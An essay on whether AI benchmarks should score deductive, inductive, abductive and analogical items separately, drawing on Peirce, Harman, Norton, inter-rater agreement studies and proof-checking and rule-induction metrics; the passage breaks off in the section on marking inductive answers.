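# Should AI evaluations be stratified by the type of inference a task demands?

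## Four types of inference and the case for scoring them separately

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by running it on a set of questions or tasks and scoring its answers. Each question or task is an item, and a fixed collection of items with a scoring method is a benchmark. The metric is the rule that turns an answer into a score. For a multiple-choice item, the metric can be exact match, which gives one point if the system picks the correct option and zero otherwise. For a mathematical proof, it can be a program that checks every step.

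Evaluators often summarise a system's results as aggregate accuracy, the share of all items it answered correctly, regardless of the mix of items. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, points out that people use this number to judge both how well the system did on a particular benchmark and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. To estimate performance on that wider population, an evaluator has to say what counts as similar, which is hard when a benchmark mixes several kinds of task. Reasoning benchmarks have this problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, observes that measured reasoning performance often amounts to answer accuracy, even when the benchmark carries a label as broad as "general reasoning ability".

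Logicians have long divided reasoning into types, and four recur in work on language models: deductive, inductive, abductive and analogical. Stratifying an evaluation means sorting its items into groups before testing. Each group then gets its own score, called a subscore. Test designers already stratify by school subject and by language, and they could also stratify by type of inference.

### Rule, case and result

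The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained three of the four types in 1878 using three statements about a bag of beans. Any two can serve as premises, and the type of inference depends on which one is the conclusion.

| Type | What the reasoner has | What the reasoner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: these beans came out of this bag. | Result: these beans are white. |
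| Induction | Case: these beans came out of this bag. Result: these beans are white. | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. |
| Abduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: these beans are white. | Case: these beans came out of this bag. |

Someone who knows the rule and the case can infer the beans' color without looking at them. This inference is deductive because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Induction is inference from observed cases to a general rule or to the next case. For example, a person who draws a handful of beans from the bag and finds them all white might conclude that the rest are white too, though the next handful could contain a black one.

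To illustrate abduction, Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags and a handful of white beans on the table. One of the bags holds only white beans. A fair guess is that the handful came from that bag, because that would explain why the beans are white. The guess could still be wrong, since someone may have brought the beans in from the kitchen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) draws the boundaries in the same places. Deductive conclusions follow necessarily from their premises. Inductive and abductive conclusions both go beyond their premises, but abduction appeals to explanation while induction appeals only to observed frequencies. The entry adds that new information can undo an inductive or abductive conclusion even when the original premises still hold, whereas it can undo a valid deduction only by showing that a premise was false. In its example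 of abduction, Tim and Harry end their friendship in a terrible row, and someone later sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they made up, but that conclusion no longer looks safe once it emerges that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss.

Abduction has two stages, hypothesis generation (producing candidate explanations) and hypothesis selection (choosing among them). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Peirce coined the word for forming hypotheses, but most philosophers today use it for judging which explanation is best. A test can measure generation by presenting the white beans and asking for an explanation, or selection by offering four explanations and asking for the best one.

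Analogy has no row in the table because it needs a second case to reason from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its form. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T has Q or something like it. In one of the entry's examples, the square has the largest area among all rectangles with the same perimeter, so one might conjecture that the cube has the largest volume among all boxes with the same surface area. The reasoner matches rectangle to box, perimeter to surface area, area to volume and square to cube, then infers that the same relation holds for boxes. The conjecture is true, but the analogy alone does not prove it. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) emphasizes this matching of relations. The same system of relations holds in both cases, and the things related need not look alike.

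Each of these definitions assigns the type of inference to the task, based on the relation between what the solver receives and what it has to supply. The type doesn't determine how a system gets from one to the other. For example, a language model might answer a deductive item by remembering the answer from its training data.

### All four types in one repair job

Suppose an online shop starts returning error pages. The shop runs on a web server, which fetches prices and stock levels from a separate database server. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in its handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes diagnosis as a loop in which engineers propose possible causes and test them until they find the real one. It uses a similar pair of machines as an example.

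The engineer on duty starts with the logs. Forty requests have failed, all forty needed the database, and pages that don't need it loaded normally. The engineer concludes by induction that any request that needs the database will fail.

The engineer next asks why the errors are occurring. Google's chapter gives two possible causes, that the network between the machines has failed or that the database is refusing connections. Either would explain the errors, so proposing them is abduction, though only the first half of it, which is generating hypotheses. To choose between them, the engineer works out what each would imply. If the database is refusing the web server's connections, an attempt to log in with the web server's own credentials will fail. If the network is down, a ping (a short message that asks another machine to reply) will get no answer. These predictions are deductions, and they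 are reliable only if their premises are true. Google warns that a firewall may block pings from an engineer's workstation but allow them from the web server, in which case a missing reply would not show whether the network is down.

Suppose the ping gets a reply but the login fails. The network is fine and the database is rejecting the web server's login, but the engineer still has to find out why. Last spring the mail server lost contact with its staff directory after someone changed a password on one machine and forgot to change it on the other. The web server depends on the database much as the mail server depended on the directory, so the engineer reasons by analogy that the password is worth checking first.

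Real diagnoses contain the same mixture of inferences, with more mistakes. On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, caused visitors to see error pages for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025). The errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault, and the company's status page also went down, although it runs on entirely separate infrastructure. Engineers suspected a very large attack and worried that it continued a recent series. They were using abduction, with some help from analogy, and their conclusion was wrong because the fault was internal and the status page had failed by coincidence.

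The real cause was a change in database permissions, which filled a configuration file with duplicate entries. Cloudflare's software accepted at most 200 entries in that file and crashed on anything longer. The new file had more than 200, so the crash follows by deduction. The team then tried an older version of the file, saw the service recover, and inferred by induction that the old file would work on every machine, so they sent it out to the whole network.

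A grader who recorded only whether the service came back would mark this as a success and miss the mistaken theory about an attack. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) call tasks that require several kinds of reasoning "integrated" and tasks that isolate one kind "core". Stratifying by inference type requires core items, or something close to them. The outage would supply some: "The program crashes on any file with more than 200 entries, and this file has 230; what happens?" is a deductive item, and "Here are the error logs; what went wrong?" is an abductive one.

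### Different metrics and separate scores

Discussions of whether evaluators should treat these two items differently often conflate two proposals. The first is to use a different metric for each type of inference. A program could check the answer about the 230 entries, while the diagnosis might need an expert with a list of acceptable causes. The second is to report a separate score for each type, so that readers see four scores instead of one.

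Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, provide terms for distinguishing separate scores from separate scoring rules. They trace every published score along a path with up to five levels, of which the last three are the benchmark, the split (a subcategory of the benchmark) and the metric. In their example, the claim that the language model GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, traces back to accuracy on the "advanced-math" split of a benchmark called MATH-500. Reporting separate scores by inference type would add a new set of splits, while using a different scoring rule for each type would change the metric, and neither change requires the other.

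Either proposal can therefore be right without the other. An evaluator could use only multiple-choice questions, grade them all by exact match and still publish a separate score for each of the four types of inference. Another could send deductive items to a proof checker and abductive items to a panel of experts, convert the results to a scale from 0 to 1 and publish only the average. Schools similarly combine an essay and a multiple-choice paper into one grade.

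If evaluations use different metrics for different types of inference, a score of 70 per cent from a proof checker may not mean the same thing as 70 per cent from an expert panel. Averaging the two scores is then dubious, which is a reason to report them separately. But a gap between them is also hard to interpret, since the panel may just be the stricter grader.

It is not always clear which of the two proposals a paper supports. In *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) review the performance of language models type by type and call accuracy insufficient for assessing logical reasoning. Their review could be read as support for both proposals, although they do not match a metric to each type. Most of the metrics they recommend, such as whether a model gives the same answer to logically equivalent questions or copes with unfamiliar data, apply to logical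 reasoning in general. *Measuring AI Reasoning* instead recommends grading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, as well as the answer itself. Evaluators could do that with or without sorting the items by type.

### The argument in six premises

The full case for stratifying by inference type, with its own metrics and its own scores, rests on six premises.

1. The types are distinct, and evaluators can assign tasks to them. The bean example makes this look easy, but real tasks are messier. The labelling instructions in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which define all four types in a sentence each, ask for the "primary" type of reasoning that a task demands, a wording that allows for tasks with more than one.

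2. Success must be judged differently in each type. A deductive conclusion either follows or it does not. For an inductive item such as "2, 4, 8, what comes next?", 16 is right if the numbers double and 14 is right if the gaps grow by two. An exact-match metric that accepts only 16 would mark down a defensible answer.

3. Systems perform differently across types for reasons other than difficulty or format. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, pairs published results and finds that strong deductive performance does not reliably go with strong abductive performance. The results come from different datasets, though. The abductive items may just have been harder, or one dataset may have offered two options to guess between and another none, and the survey itself calls for more experiments under comparable conditions.

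4. An aggregate hides these differences. Aggregate accuracy is a weighted average of the subscores, with each type's share of the items as its weight. Take a test with 70 deductive items and 10 of each other type. One system gets 68 of the deductive items right and 4 of each other type. Another gets 56 and 8. Both score 80 per cent, though the first is right on only 40 per cent of everything that is not deduction. The arithmetic is beyond dispute. Whether real systems differ this much is a matter for experiment.

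5. Separate scores by type say something that neither a total nor another division says. If systems that do well on one type do well on all of them, a single general factor accounts for most of the variation and the total is enough. Other divisions compete as well. NIST's analysis of 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions found the chemistry questions especially hard for them, so a split by subject already tells a reader something. A split by inference type would have to add to that.

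6. Someone would decide differently on knowing it. A company might let an AI agent apply known repairs to its servers but insist that a person confirm any diagnosis, if it knew that the agent deduced well and explained badly. If the company would require a person's approval for both anyway, the extra scores change nothing.

The case for using different metrics for different types of inference depends only on premises 1 and 2. The evaluator has to know which items are deductive before sending them to a proof checker, and needs a reason to grade the others differently. Nobody has to act on the differences between types, because a more accurate total is enough of a benefit. A looser version of the proposal does not need premise 1, because evaluators could choose a suitable grading rule for each item without identifying its type.

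Separate scores require premise 1 and premises 3 to 6. They do not require premise 2, as the all-multiple-choice test shows, but they require more overall than the other proposal, and the last four premises depend on one another. If systems did equally well on every type of inference, an aggregate score would not hide any differences between types. If they differed only because of format, the four subscores would still be unequal, but their labels would be misleading, and the evaluator would do better to report scores by format. Even a real difference that no other division of the items reveals justifies a separate score only if somebody has a use for it, since every additional subscore needs enough items of its own to be reliable. Both proposals require premise 1, because if evaluators cannot agree on which items are abductive, they can neither choose a metric for abduction nor report a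 score for it.

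## Whether the four types are distinct and a task can be assigned to one

Premise 1 makes two claims: that the four types are distinct, and that evaluators can assign a task to one of them. Philosophers have long disputed the first. Some reduce one type to another, others recast every type as deduction, and one prominent critic denies that induction has any general rules. An evaluator can accept much of this and still sort tasks by type, because an evaluation requires only that people can tell the four kinds of task apart, not that the types are fundamental kinds of rational support.

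### Induction, abduction and explanation

The boundary between induction and abduction is the hardest to defend. Both draw conclusions that go beyond their premises and that new information can overturn, so they match on every logical property that *Wiring the 'Why'* uses to compare types of reasoning.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman went further in *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). He argued that enumerative induction, the step from "every observed A is B" to "every A is B", is not a justified form of inference in its own right. When it seems to justify a conclusion, the justification actually comes from an inference to the best explanation. Suppose someone draws a white handful from Peirce's bag and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. That person has to judge that a uniformly white bag explains the handful better than the alternatives do, such as somebody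 having put white beans on top to mislead whoever reached in. If that explanation were just as good, the conclusion would be unjustified, however many white beans had come out. Inference to the best explanation can't be reduced to enumerative induction in turn, because people also infer things that nobody has observed and counted, such as atoms.

Aizawa notes in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* that Harman also thought his view accounts for a feature of how people use the word "know". Someone who takes a date from a reference book relies on an unstated explanation, that the date is there because the author believed it and the printer copied it correctly. If a misprint happened to produce the right date, the reader would have a true belief but would not know the date. An account of the inference that mentions only past experience with reference books leaves out this explanation,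 which the misprint makes false.

Harman's argument concerns what justifies a conclusion, so it does not affect the difference between "What color are the rest of the beans in this bag?" and "Why are there white beans on the table?" A labeller can see that the first question requires a generalisation and the second an explanation without settling what makes either answer reasonable. But the argument does reveal a weakness in carelessly written inductive items. If the sample might be biased, the solver also has to compare explanations. Stating that the beans were drawn at random removes most of that work.

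Other writers do the opposite and count abduction as a kind of induction. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, uses "induction" for any legitimate inference that goes beyond what deduction allows. A benchmark with "inductive" in its name could therefore contain number series, detective stories or both, so two benchmarks with that label may have little in common.

Abduction also has an internal boundary problem, between generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Peirce described it in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Harman was mainly concerned with choosing, and the philosopher Peter Lipton later combined the two stages in one account. *Wiring the 'Why'* adopts a similar definition for work on language models and links the mixed results in that work to the lack of a shared definition. One survey found abduction the easiest of the three classical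 types for models, while another study found that models often struggled with it. ART, a dataset of everyday stories, has a separate task for each stage, and a single subscore that pooled them would hide which of the two a system could do.

### Analogy as a compound

Analogy faces a different objection, that it's a combination of the other types rather than a fourth one. Aristotle described an argument from example that works this way. The Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil, and therefore it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight their own neighbours, the Thebans. The first step is induction from a single case and the second is deduction.

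Peirce added a third ingredient. In a passage from 1883, which *Functional Logic • Inquiry and Analogy • 7* (2023) quotes, he called analogy "an induction and an hypothesis followed by a deduction", where "hypothesis" was his name for abduction. The engineer repairing the online shop reasoned from an earlier fault in a mail server, and Peirce's analysis would divide that reasoning like this:

- Abduction: the web server shows the same signs as the mail server did, so it may have the same sort of fault.
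- Induction: the mail server's fault came from a changed password, so faults of that sort come from changed passwords.
- Deduction: the web server has a fault of that sort, so a changed password caused it.

*Analogy (Paradeigma) as composed inference in Aristotle and Peirce* defends Aristotle's account of analogy as clear and sufficient, and rejects Peirce's as confused. So even people who agree that analogy is a compound inference disagree about its components.

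Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, doubts that Aristotle's pattern covers most analogies. A single case can sometimes support a general rule, as in a carefully controlled experiment on a substance whose nature is stable, but most people who argue by analogy don't have such a case. The first case is also redundant once the rule is available, because anyone who knows that war against neighbours is an evil can apply this to the Thebans without having heard of the Phocians. Nor does the pattern help with the hardest part of an analogy, working out which similarities matter. Aristotle also recognised another kind of argument, from likeness, in which the speaker never states or establishes a general rule.

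The compound view might still be right about logic, but it matters less for an evaluation, because only analogical items require the solver to match a second case to the first. The view does affect how to interpret a wrong answer. A system that blames the wrong component in the web server would get the same analogical subscore whether it matched the two machines badly or matched them well but drew a poor general lesson from the mail server.

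### Hidden premises

Deductivism is the view that all good arguments are deductively valid, and that those that don't look valid have unstated premises. Govier explains in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that any argument can be made valid by adding one premise, which says that if the stated premises are all true, so is the conclusion. The engineer's induction then becomes: forty requests that needed the database failed; if those forty failed, every request that needs it will fail; so every request that needs it will fail.

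This method makes every argument valid, so there are no inductions, analogies, inferences to the best explanation or fallacies, and the only way to criticise an argument is to dispute a premise. But deciding whether the added premise is true takes the same work as deciding whether the original inference was good, so Govier considers the addition useless. More informative additions can require many premises. When Govier tried to complete a short argument about whether common sense in Voltaire's time was the same as ours, five extra premises may still have been too few.

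Deductivism works better when background knowledge covers every factor that determines the conclusion. In an example from the Stanford entry, a used car's value to a particular buyer depends entirely on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match on all six, the value of one follows deductively from the value of the other. The comparison is still needed, because the rule alone doesn't give a value. By contrast, in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that meperidine made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously observed only with morphine, and conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Meperidine does relieve pain, but Schaumann had no list of every factor that determines what a drug does, so nobody could have turned the analogy into a deduction.

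The car example is deductive if the question states the rule about the six factors and analogical if it doesn't, even though the correct answer is the same. This makes labelling items awkward, because the label has to depend on the text the solver sees.

A task's classification also has to follow the standard that its question sets. Godden, in *Deductivism as an Interpretative Strategy* (2005), holds that rewriting someone's argument as a deduction is justified only if that person is aiming, or should be aiming, at the deductive standard. This is often hard to establish about a speaker in a debate, but a test writer can choose the standard by asking either what must be true or what is most likely. Shanahan (2022), in *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, finds problems with every proposed way of dividing arguments into deductive and inductive, and considers dropping the division and keeping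 only the standards of assessment. Evaluation items could still be grouped by whether they ask what must be true or what is most likely.

Stratifying evaluations by type of inference would not work under some of the older definitions, several of which Govier discusses in *The Great Divide*. One counts an argument as deductive only if its premises entail its conclusion, and counts all other arguments, including bad ones, as inductive. If evaluators sorted a model's answers this way, every failed proof would count as inductive, and every model would score 100 per cent on deduction. Evaluators can avoid this by sorting the questions before anyone answers them.

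### Norton's case against general rules

Norton's objection is more fundamental than the others because it concerns what an inductive subscore could measure. Deductive logic has rules that hold for any subject. For example, "all As are B" and "this is an A" imply "this is B", whatever A and B are. Norton denies that induction has such rules and holds that whether an induction is good depends on facts about its subject.

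His main example is radium chloride. Marie Curie processed tons of uranium ore to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium, and from that small amount she and other scientists concluded that radium chloride always forms crystals of the same type as barium chloride. The rule "some As are B, so all As are B" would equally have allowed them to conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris. The rule also fails for crystal shape. A chemist with a perfect cube of table salt would not infer that every salt crystal is a perfect cube, and salt can form octahedra when urea is present. Over the preceding century, mineralogists had worked out, with great difficulty, a classification of crystals by their axes of symmetry, called the crystal system. Chemists could trust Curie's inference because they knew that the crystal system of a sample generalises to the whole substance.

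The obvious reply is that probability theory supplies the missing general rule. Let H be the hypothesis that all samples of a salt belong to one crystal system, and suppose that n samples all do. If H is true, this result was certain. If H is false, let each sample have an independent probability q of looking that way regardless. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds on H after the samples = odds on H before × 1/qⁿ

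With enough samples the odds become arbitrarily high, but Curie had only a few. Three samples raise the odds eightfold if q is 0.5 but by less than 50% if q is 0.9, and the theorem doesn't supply q. More important for Norton, the calculation can't start until somebody has described the crystals by their system instead of their shape or location, and by then most of the inductive work is done.

Norton takes the same view of analogy. The Stanford entry gives an example of how a rule that merely counts similarities can fail. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, shares its logical properties with "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that's no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. Bartha (2020), replying to Norton, accepts that analogy has no universal formal pattern. In the Stanford entry, though, he objects that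 Norton's theory leaves no useful way to evaluate most analogies, because the fact that would justify them is often what is in doubt.

If Norton is right, people can still recognise a task that asks for a generalisation, but there is no all-purpose inductive skill for the subscore to measure. A deductive item can use invented words, since "all wugs are blue" works as well as any other premise, but a solver asked to generalise about wugs has no idea whether they tend to share a colour. Evaluators would need to spread inductive items over many subjects, or a low score might only show that a model knew little about one of them, such as crystals. They could instead state the relevant facts in each question, but with enough facts the answer follows necessarily and the item becomes deductive.

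### What a task demands and how a system answers it

Norton uses "inference" for a logical relation between statements, which holds whatever anyone is thinking. Psychologists often use the word for a mental process. Feeney and Heit's collection of psychological research, *Inductive Reasoning*, distinguishes a "problem view" of induction from a "process view" and warns that the literature has largely confused them. Researchers who use induction problems have tended to test different psychological theories from those who use deduction problems, so a difference between theories can look like a difference between kinds of thinking.

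Labels by inference type take the problem view, so a deductive item stays deductive even when a language model answers it from memory.

Less obviously, multiple choice can let a solver answer an item that demands abduction by using deduction alone. Suppose a solver is told that the online shop's database pages fail, that its other pages load, and that the database server answers a ping from the web server. The solver must then choose the best of four explanations: the web server has lost power, the cable between the machines has been cut, the database server is switched off, or the database is rejecting the web server's password. Each of the first three contradicts one of the reported facts, so the solver can eliminate them and choose the fourth without considering whether it is a good explanation, or even knowing what a password is.

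Test writers can make these detours less useful. They can use new names and numbers so that memory helps less. They can prevent elimination by writing wrong options that fit all the evidence but explain it less well, or by asking for an answer in the model's own words. None of this guarantees that the model uses the intended type of inference. A score of 80 per cent on abductive items means only that the model correctly answered 80 per cent of a set of questions asking for explanations. That may be enough for a company that wants explanations for similar faults. But if the company expects the same success on faults unlike any in the test, it is relying on a claim about how the model reaches its answers, which the score alone can't support.

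### Three hard items

Some inferences fit two definitions. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. Mountain peaks on Earth also catch the sun before the land around them, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. His inference is both an analogy with Earth and an explanation of the points of light. A test item based on it can be clearly labeled only by its wording. "What could these points of light be?" calls for an explanation, while an item that describes sunrise over the Alps and then asks what the moon's surface is like calls for an analogy.

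A workable rule is to ask what the item leaves out. Three common kinds of item show how far that goes.

In the first, the solver has to continue the number series 3, 6, 12, 24. The solver must find the rule from these cases, so the item is inductive. Once the solver has found that each number is double the one before, getting to 48 is a trivial deduction. If the rule were given in the question, only that deduction would remain. Harman might add that doubling is the best explanation of why these four numbers appear in this order. By that reasoning, nearly every inductive item is also abductive, so an evaluator who wants two labels has to reserve abduction for questions about why something happened.

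The second is a grid puzzle from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change, and must produce the "after" version of a new grid. Suppose the red squares fall to the bottom row in every pair. Finding that rule from the examples is induction. Applying it to the new grid is deduction, which is not trivial here because a solver can know the rule and still put a square in the wrong place. Someone could also treat the puzzle as an analogy, since the new grid relates to its answer as each "before" grid relates to its "after" grid. *Wiring the 'Why'* classifies Mini-ARC, a version with five-by-five grids, as abduction, on the grounds that the solver infers a hidden rule that accounts for the observed changes. All four labels are defensible. Asking what the item leaves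 out favours induction, because the item gives cases and omits the general rule, but this test leaves the deductive part unlabelled.

The third is a medical diagnosis item that describes a patient's symptoms and test results, names four diseases and asks which is most likely. The solver must infer a cause, so the item is abductive, and *Wiring the 'Why'* places DDXPlus, a dataset of diagnoses, under hypothesis selection. Small additions would change its type. A table showing how many earlier patients with the same findings had each disease would make it inductive, because the solver could answer from frequencies. A checklist stating that anyone with three of five listed signs has the disease would make it deductive. Because the item supplies the options, a good score is not evidence that the system would have thought of the right disease unprompted.

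### How far labellers agree

Labels are most secure when the test's builders create the items. ProofWriter, a dataset of small sets of facts and rules in English, includes an abductive task where the solver must find the missing fact that would make a conclusion provable. The task is abductive by construction, so nobody has to guess which type of inference it requires.

Labelling existing questions by type of inference requires judgement. The instructions in *Beyond Confidence* are to identify a task's "primary" type of reasoning. For LogiEval, a benchmark of exam questions, a language model proposed each label and three annotators decided the final one. Resolving disagreements gives every question a label, but readers also need to know how often the labellers disagreed at first.

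The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two labellers agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each label 70 out of 100 items as deductive and 30 as something else. If they did this at random, they would both choose "deductive" on about 49 items and "something else" on about 9, so they would agree on about 58. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, a much weaker result than 80 per cent.

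*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows that labelling can go badly wrong even when it is clear which answers are correct. The study began as an attempt to count a mistake in school mathematics that Beesetty called Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem, then drops or misuses it. Twelve models worked on 22 problems in a total of eleven languages, which produced 2,316 usable records. A separate run of Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was right and looked for evidence of several kinds of mistake. A program then tested the categories in a fixed order and applied the first that fitted.

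The program tested for Collapse first, and Collapse was the most common mistake in all twelve models. Half of the wrong answers, 775 of 1,546, contained evidence of more than one kind of mistake. When Beesetty tested first for Reasoning Drift, where a solution begins correctly and a later error spreads, Drift became the most common mistake in eleven of the twelve models. Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent, depending on the order of the tests. Someone who has to name the primary inference in an ARC puzzle has a similar problem when more than one type fits, and habitually considering induction first could change the size of the inductive group even if the puzzles stayed the same.

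Beesetty then asked native speakers of the eleven languages, and two other models, to judge a sample of 179 answers. They agreed closely with the inspector about which answers were correct, but hardly at all about which wrong answers were cases of Collapse.

| Compared with the inspector | Kappa: is the answer correct? | Kappa: is the mistake Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
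| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

The native speakers' score of 0.093 is based on 142 wrong answers. They and the inspector agreed on 72 of these (50.7 per cent), both seeing Collapse in 38 and both seeing none in 34. Chance alone would have produced 45.7 per cent agreement.

To test whether the category was too vague to use, Beesetty recruited a second native speaker for each language. On the 121 answers where both people gave a definite verdict, they agreed 83.5 per cent of the time, for a kappa of 0.659. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, but the inspector model's verdicts differed from theirs. When Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions that the people had received, its kappa with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the answers it could classify. Those instructions had a narrower definition,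 an example and a single yes-or-no question, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Two people who have read the same example may also agree partly because of it. The second group had also marked 21 answers as unclear, and counting all of those as Collapse would lower the human kappa to 0.467.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from faulty questions. One problem mentions dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key gave the share of spotted puppies as 89 per cent, but the translated text supported 11 per cent. Most of the models answered the question as translated. The inspector saw Collapse in 27 of the 32 answers to these versions, while the two groups of people saw it in only 4 and 8.

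These figures come from judges classifying answers for one category of mistake in school mathematics, so they don't measure agreement about inference types. Labelling questions could be easier, since the labeller has only the question to read, or harder, since philosophers disagree about where the boundaries are. An evaluator can still apply the same method before reporting subscores by inference type, by having two people label the same items independently, publishing their kappa for each type, and repeating any labelling by a model with the definitions in a different order. If the inductive and abductive groups change size when the order changes, the difference between their scores means little.

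### Rating every type instead of choosing one

Instead of choosing a single label, evaluators can rate how much each item demands each type of inference, say from 0 to 3. A formal proof might get 3 for deduction and 0 for the rest. The ARC puzzle might get 3 for induction and 1 for deduction, and the diagnosis 3 for abduction and 1 for deduction. Evaluators then don't have to choose between types that tie, and the ratings still record the deductive part of the puzzle. Researchers have tried ratings on a benchmark built from the detective game Watson & Holmes.

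Turning the ratings into scores is harder. One method is to weight each answer by the item's rating for a type. Suppose a system gets the proof and the diagnosis right and the puzzle wrong. Its deduction score is the deductive weight of the items it got right (3 + 1) divided by the total (3 + 1 + 1), or 80 per cent. It loses the other 20 per cent on the puzzle, where it may have inferred the wrong rule but applied it correctly. A single right-or-wrong result can't show which step failed. More items would help only if their demands varied independently, which they don't if every inductive item also requires some deduction.

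Ratings may be no easier to agree on either. Each item now needs four judgements, and a rater may rate a step highly because it's difficult rather than because the item depends on it. Beesetty's inspector had to search every answer for every kind of mistake, which Beesetty suggests may have encouraged it to find some. It reported Collapse in 66.2 per cent of the wrong answers in the sample, while the native speakers reported it in 36.6 per cent. Raters who have to look for all four types of inference in every item could rate the minor ones too highly in the same way.

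Ratings work better for selecting items than for scoring them. An evaluator can have independent raters rate every item, keep the items where they agree that one type dominates, and calculate ordinary subscores from those. The evaluator can score the remaining items as a mixed group or split them into separate questions. An ARC puzzle splits easily into one question where the system must state the rule and another where it is given the rule and must produce the finished grid.

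## What counts as a right answer for each type

After grouping the items, the evaluator has to decide how to mark the answers. Premise 2 is that success means something different for each type of inference. Logically, this is hard to dispute, since a deductive conclusion has to follow from its premises, while an abductive explanation only has to be better than its rivals. It is less clear that each type needs its own metric, because evaluators have at least half a dozen ways to mark abductive answers alone, and several work just as well for induction.

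### Deduction

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation where its premises are true. Many deductive items ask only whether a conclusion follows, so exact match is enough to mark answers such as "yes", "no" or "the facts leave it open". Tests differ in whether they also mark the reasoning. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) contrasts LogiQA, a multiple-choice test that counts only the final answer, with PrOntoQA, which also checks each step of the proof.

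An item might state that every wug is a dax, that every dax is blue and that Rex is a wug, then ask whether Rex must be blue. The right answer is yes. A model could reach it by misreading the first rule as "every dax is a wug" and arguing that, since daxes are both wugs and blue, all wugs must be blue. Both steps are wrong, but exact-match scoring gives the answer full marks. If the same model is then told that Fay is a dax and asked whether Fay must be a wug, the same misreading produces another yes, although the facts leave the question open.

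A right answer with an invalid proof should fail when the score is supposed to measure deduction. A deduction differs from a good guess because its premises guarantee the conclusion, and an invalid proof doesn't show that they do. Marking the proof also removes most of the credit for luck, since random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no items right but almost never produces a valid proof. Someone who only needs the conclusion may still care about the answer alone, so an evaluator can report both the share of answers that were right and the share that were right with a valid proof.

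If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker can mark it. The checker accepts any proof in which every line follows from earlier lines by an allowed rule, so the evaluator doesn't need a reference proof. This is useful because even a deductive task has many right answers when it asks for a proof.

The checker's main weakness is that it can't catch translation errors. If someone has translated "only members may enter" as "all members may enter", it will certify a proof of the wrong claim. It will also reject a good argument that skips a step any human reader would fill in.

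### Induction

The series 2, 4, 8 can continue to 16 by doubling. It can also continue to 14 by the rule n² − n + 2, where n is the position, since this rule gives 2, 4, 8 and 14 for the first four positions. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

In fact, any number at all can come next. Take the rule

2ⁿ + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

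The second part is zero in the first three positions for any k, and 6k in the fourth. Setting k to 14 makes the next number 100. An answer key that accepts only 16 therefore rewards a preference for simple or familiar rules as well as the ability to find a rule that fits. But the evaluator can't accept every answer that comes with a fitting rule, because then no answer would be wrong.

One alternative is to ask for the rule and check it against the cases the solver saw. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, measured how often wrong rules pass this check. Each problem describes several small worlds of a few objects each and marks the objects that fall under an unknown concept. The model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. A program can test the formula on every object in these worlds, then on worlds the model never saw.

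GPT-5.6 Sol had several attempts at each of 64 deliberately hard problems. It found a formula that fitted all the given worlds for 78.1 per cent of them, but a formula that also held in all the new worlds for only 29.7 per cent. Models often wrote long formulas that handled the given worlds case by case instead of finding what they had in common. Across the experiment, formulas no longer than the one used to build the problem always held in the new worlds, while at most 1.7 per cent of those more than 25 elements longer did.

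The choice between these two checks can change which of two methods a developer would prefer. Batzoglou also tried a method in which a program repaired the models' failed formulas and fed the results back to them. With Grok 4.5, this raised the share of problems with a fitting formula from 37.5 to 51.6 per cent, but lowered the share with a formula that held in the new worlds from 25.0 to 18.8 per cent. That drop is only from 16 problems to 12, so it could be due to chance.

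Evaluators can also mark only a model's predictions on held-out cases, which it hasn't seen, and not ask it to state the rule. They then don't have to judge how the model words its rule, and a model that has merely memorised the examples does badly. But a model may predict well without being able to state the rule, and a scientist may need the rule.

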